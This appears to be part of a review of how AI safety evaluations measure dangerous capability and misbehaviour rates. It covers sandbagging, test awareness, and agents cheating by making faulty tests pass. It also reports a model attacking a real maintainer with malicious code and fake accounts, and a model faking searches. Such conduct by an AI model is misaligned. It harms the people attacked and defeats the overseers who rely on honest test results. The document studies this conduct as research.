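| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | Look for models or people who fail the proxy but manage a harmless equivalent of the dangerous task | Shortcuts that exist only in the dangerous task |
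| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability (elicitation) | Give independent teams more time, better tools and the right to retrain the model; hide an ability in a model and see whether they find it | Later techniques, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Precursor abilities always come first | Check the order in which past models gained them | New training methods that change the order |
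| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to act in | Test often during training | Jumps between two tests |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability | Have outsiders audit compute, data and methods | Changes whose importance nobody has noticed |
| Forecasts of future abilities are accurate | Record forecasts before training and score them afterwards | A break in the trend |

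The first test can also give an estimate of the total number of threats. If two teams each list 20 threats and 16 appear on both lists, they have found 24 between them. Each team found 80% of the other's threats, which suggests a total of about 25. If only 8 appear on both lists, the same reasoning suggests a total of about 50, of which the teams have found 32. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same threats, which is likely when they share a profession.

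Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can try to learn what attackers know. But they see no clear way to justify the assumptions about proxies and elicitation for AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative. Such a system might find a way to cause harm that needs none of the tested skills, or hide what it can do.

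The jump on AISI's range shows how the assumption about the gap can fail. An evaluator who used only that range would have seen no success from GPT-5.6 Sol and complete success from the next model tested. The easier range gave some warning in April, so a series of tests of increasing difficulty is safer than a single test.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop the development of high-risk systems when a developer can't justify its assumptions, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would halt such development now, whatever the test results. People who think the risk is small will find a halt excessive, though others may see it as the purpose of the rule.

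Proxy tasks are also only useful for ruling out danger. If a dangerous task requires a skill, a model without the skill can't do the task, but a model with the skill may still fail at another part of it. Biology benchmarks could therefore help rule out danger while models scored below experts. The post published by METR argues that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers can't tell from benchmarks alone whether the risk is acceptable and need trials as well.

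Trials are slow, however, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model in between. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because building them takes months. This plan assumes that a developer can correct a mistake after release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one people have already downloaded.

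## From misbehaviour rates in tests to rates in use

A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a computer network, but not whether it would do so without being asked. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests from alignment tests, which have to establish whether a model will misbehave. Evaluators usually express a model's tendency to misbehave as a rate, the share of runs in which it does so.

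A rate has a true zero and equal units, so a model that misbehaves in 2% of test runs does so twice as often as one that misbehaves in 1%. People make the proportionality assumption when they take the rate in tests as the rate in use, or assume that halving the rate in tests halves the rate in use.

A misbehaviour rate also depends on which transcripts the evaluator counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for tests in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. The rate is about one in 47,000 by the first count and one in 120 million by the second. Most of the 481 million transcripts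 probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate is poor evidence of how often it does so when it can.

### What clean test results can rule out

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When none is seen, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, which is close to 3/*n*.

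| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The bound requires independent trials. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the scenario. The 3,000 runs then count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

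It also requires tests and uses to come from the same distribution. The rate in use is an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, a model might never misbehave in ordinary work but do so 5% of the time after repeated failures at a task. If 2% of real uses involve such failures, it will misbehave about 1,000 times in a million uses. A test set without them would show no misbehaviour, however large it was. If half the tests involved them, the measured rate would be 2.5%, 25 times the rate in use.

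### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer can't run a billion tests, but it can look for requests that come close to getting a dangerous answer. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability and uses it to predict failures that no test has yet produced.

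Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample will contain more extreme ones. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years, describes how the maximum grows with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability *p* into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

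For a broad class of distributions, the share *S* of requests that score above ψ follows a simple law once ψ is high enough:

log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* below zero.

The highest score among *n* requests should be near the level that only one request in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives

ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

so the highest score rises in a straight line with log *n*. In terms of the original probability, −log *p* falls as a power of *n*. Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line.

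Here is a made-up example, in which −log *p* shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computing power, they mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence.

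The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so they tended to be too high, which is the more cautious error.

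The method did better at predicting how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability, and was typically off by a factor of six or seven. With that accuracy, a developer can judge whether to expect a handful of failures or thousands, but not whether a new model is twice as safe as an old one. The predictions also covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the tests, all from the same source. Real services handle billions of requests, and people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses.

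### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, and had an unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

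Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

The simulation's predictions were more useful when a rate did change. Among misbehaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. An existing set of OpenAI tests, which reuses prompts that have provoked misbehaviour before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material. In those categories, the OpenAI tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, about the same as chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time.

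The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

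Outsiders can't use private conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were mostly within a factor of 11 of the observed rates. The line relating the two sets of rates had a slope of 1.2. If they fitted it to logarithms, as seems likely, a slope of 1 would mean exact proportionality, and a slope of 1.2 means that a tenfold difference in one set of rates goes with a 16-fold difference in the other.

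Neither study provides much evidence about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of catching it is about 10%, yet a billion real conversations would include about 100 such catastrophes.

### How other agents change a model's behaviour

Misbehaviour rates can also change while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, they typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

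Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, deliberately changed the circumstances. AI agents received programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

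When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A test of single agents can't predict the rate of cheating in a team, because that rate depends on how often agents see each other cheat, which the test doesn't measure. Given these two figures, if 5% of agents in a company see an accepted cheat, about 8.5% will cheat, and if 20% see one, 22% will.

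Smaller changes also had large effects. Adding one sentence to explain that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, before any teammate had cheated. Marking a cheat as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that gap may come from differences between problems, since cheating neighbours are common only on problems that lend themselves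 to cheating. On another problem, none of 3,055 submissions broke the rule.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model's tendency can change a great deal even when the model stays the same. They are weaker evidence of how often agents cheat in real companies, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### When a model recognises a test

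Test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it, arises in tests but mostly not in ordinary use. It can bias a measured rate in either direction. A test may overstate the danger if the model attacks people it thinks are fictional but would spare real ones. It may also understate the danger, because a model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual.

Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₀ its rate in the rest. Then

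measured rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of real uses but never when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 90%, their measured rates are 9% and 1%. The newer model looks nine times as safe, although both are equally dangerous in use.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows both biases. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and cybersecurity safeguards off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Mythos 5 had described the people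 it was targeting as "personas", so it may have attacked them only because it thought they were simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. Each replay restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

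A mistaken belief about the maintainer therefore doesn't fully explain the attack. The replays are also evidence against estimating a model's behaviour from its answers to questions, because six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm.

AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often five of the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

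| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The two zeros have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but newer Claude models also recognised the alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. AISI's results can't settle whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

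Evaluators can try to correct for awareness by leaving out runs in which the model wrote, while it worked, that the situation might not be real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Leaving those out would barely change its attack rate, which would be between 59% and 61%. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It could have attacked in all, some or none of the remaining 11%, so the 32% figure is almost no evidence of what Astra does when it takes a situation to be real.

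This correction misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. That figure may overstate how often the model suspected a test during the task, because the question itself could prompt the suspicion.

The problem of models recognising tests is growing. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more test awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. A model that recognises tests could get better results on them without becoming any safer.

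Making tests resemble real use addresses the cause of the gap between misbehaviour rates in tests and in use. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployment was close to that for real conversations.

Agents are harder to test this way because their work depends on files and websites that change as they act. OpenAI used another AI model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools. When a judge model compared a real run with an imitated one, it mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses. A more perceptive model than the judge might still notice differences.

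### Whether comparisons between models carry over

Even if models misbehave at different rates in use than in tests, the ratio between two models' rates might stay the same. If every model's rate in use is its test rate multiplied by the same factor, a model that misbehaves half as often as another in tests will also misbehave half as often in use. This comparison doesn't require knowing the factor.

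It differed widely between models in Vaid's experiments. The next table shows how many agents cheated with different numbers of accepted cheats in the shared record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single accepted cheat roughly doubled Luna's cheating rate and multiplied GPT-4.1's by more than nine. GPT-4.1 cheated less often than Terra before either saw a cheat, and much more often afterwards. With 78 agents in each group, the initial difference could be due to chance, but the later one is too large to be. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. Vaid warns that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

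Two tests of overstepping also rank two OpenAI models in opposite orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's scenarios, Sol attempted delivery in 7% of runs and Astra in 32%. The tests used different tasks and counted different actions, and Astra's belief that AISI's tool responses were fabricated may have raised its rate in AISI's test. Until someone explains the reversal, neither result is a safe basis for saying which model oversteps less in use.

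The evidence is more favourable for ordinary conversation. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, both on public conversations from WildChat and in real use. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57, so the WildChat rankings reflected some of the real differences between models, but far from all of them.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 11 models from several companies on WildChat and on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating simulated situations that test for serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Two very different tests can therefore produce nearly the same ranking, but neither ranking came from real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, may explain both results. If so, the agreement would be little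 help in predicting which model is more likely to attack an outsider.

Their predictions were also much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations and contains little that resembles an agent's work, so a newer public collection with long tasks and tool use might narrow the gap.
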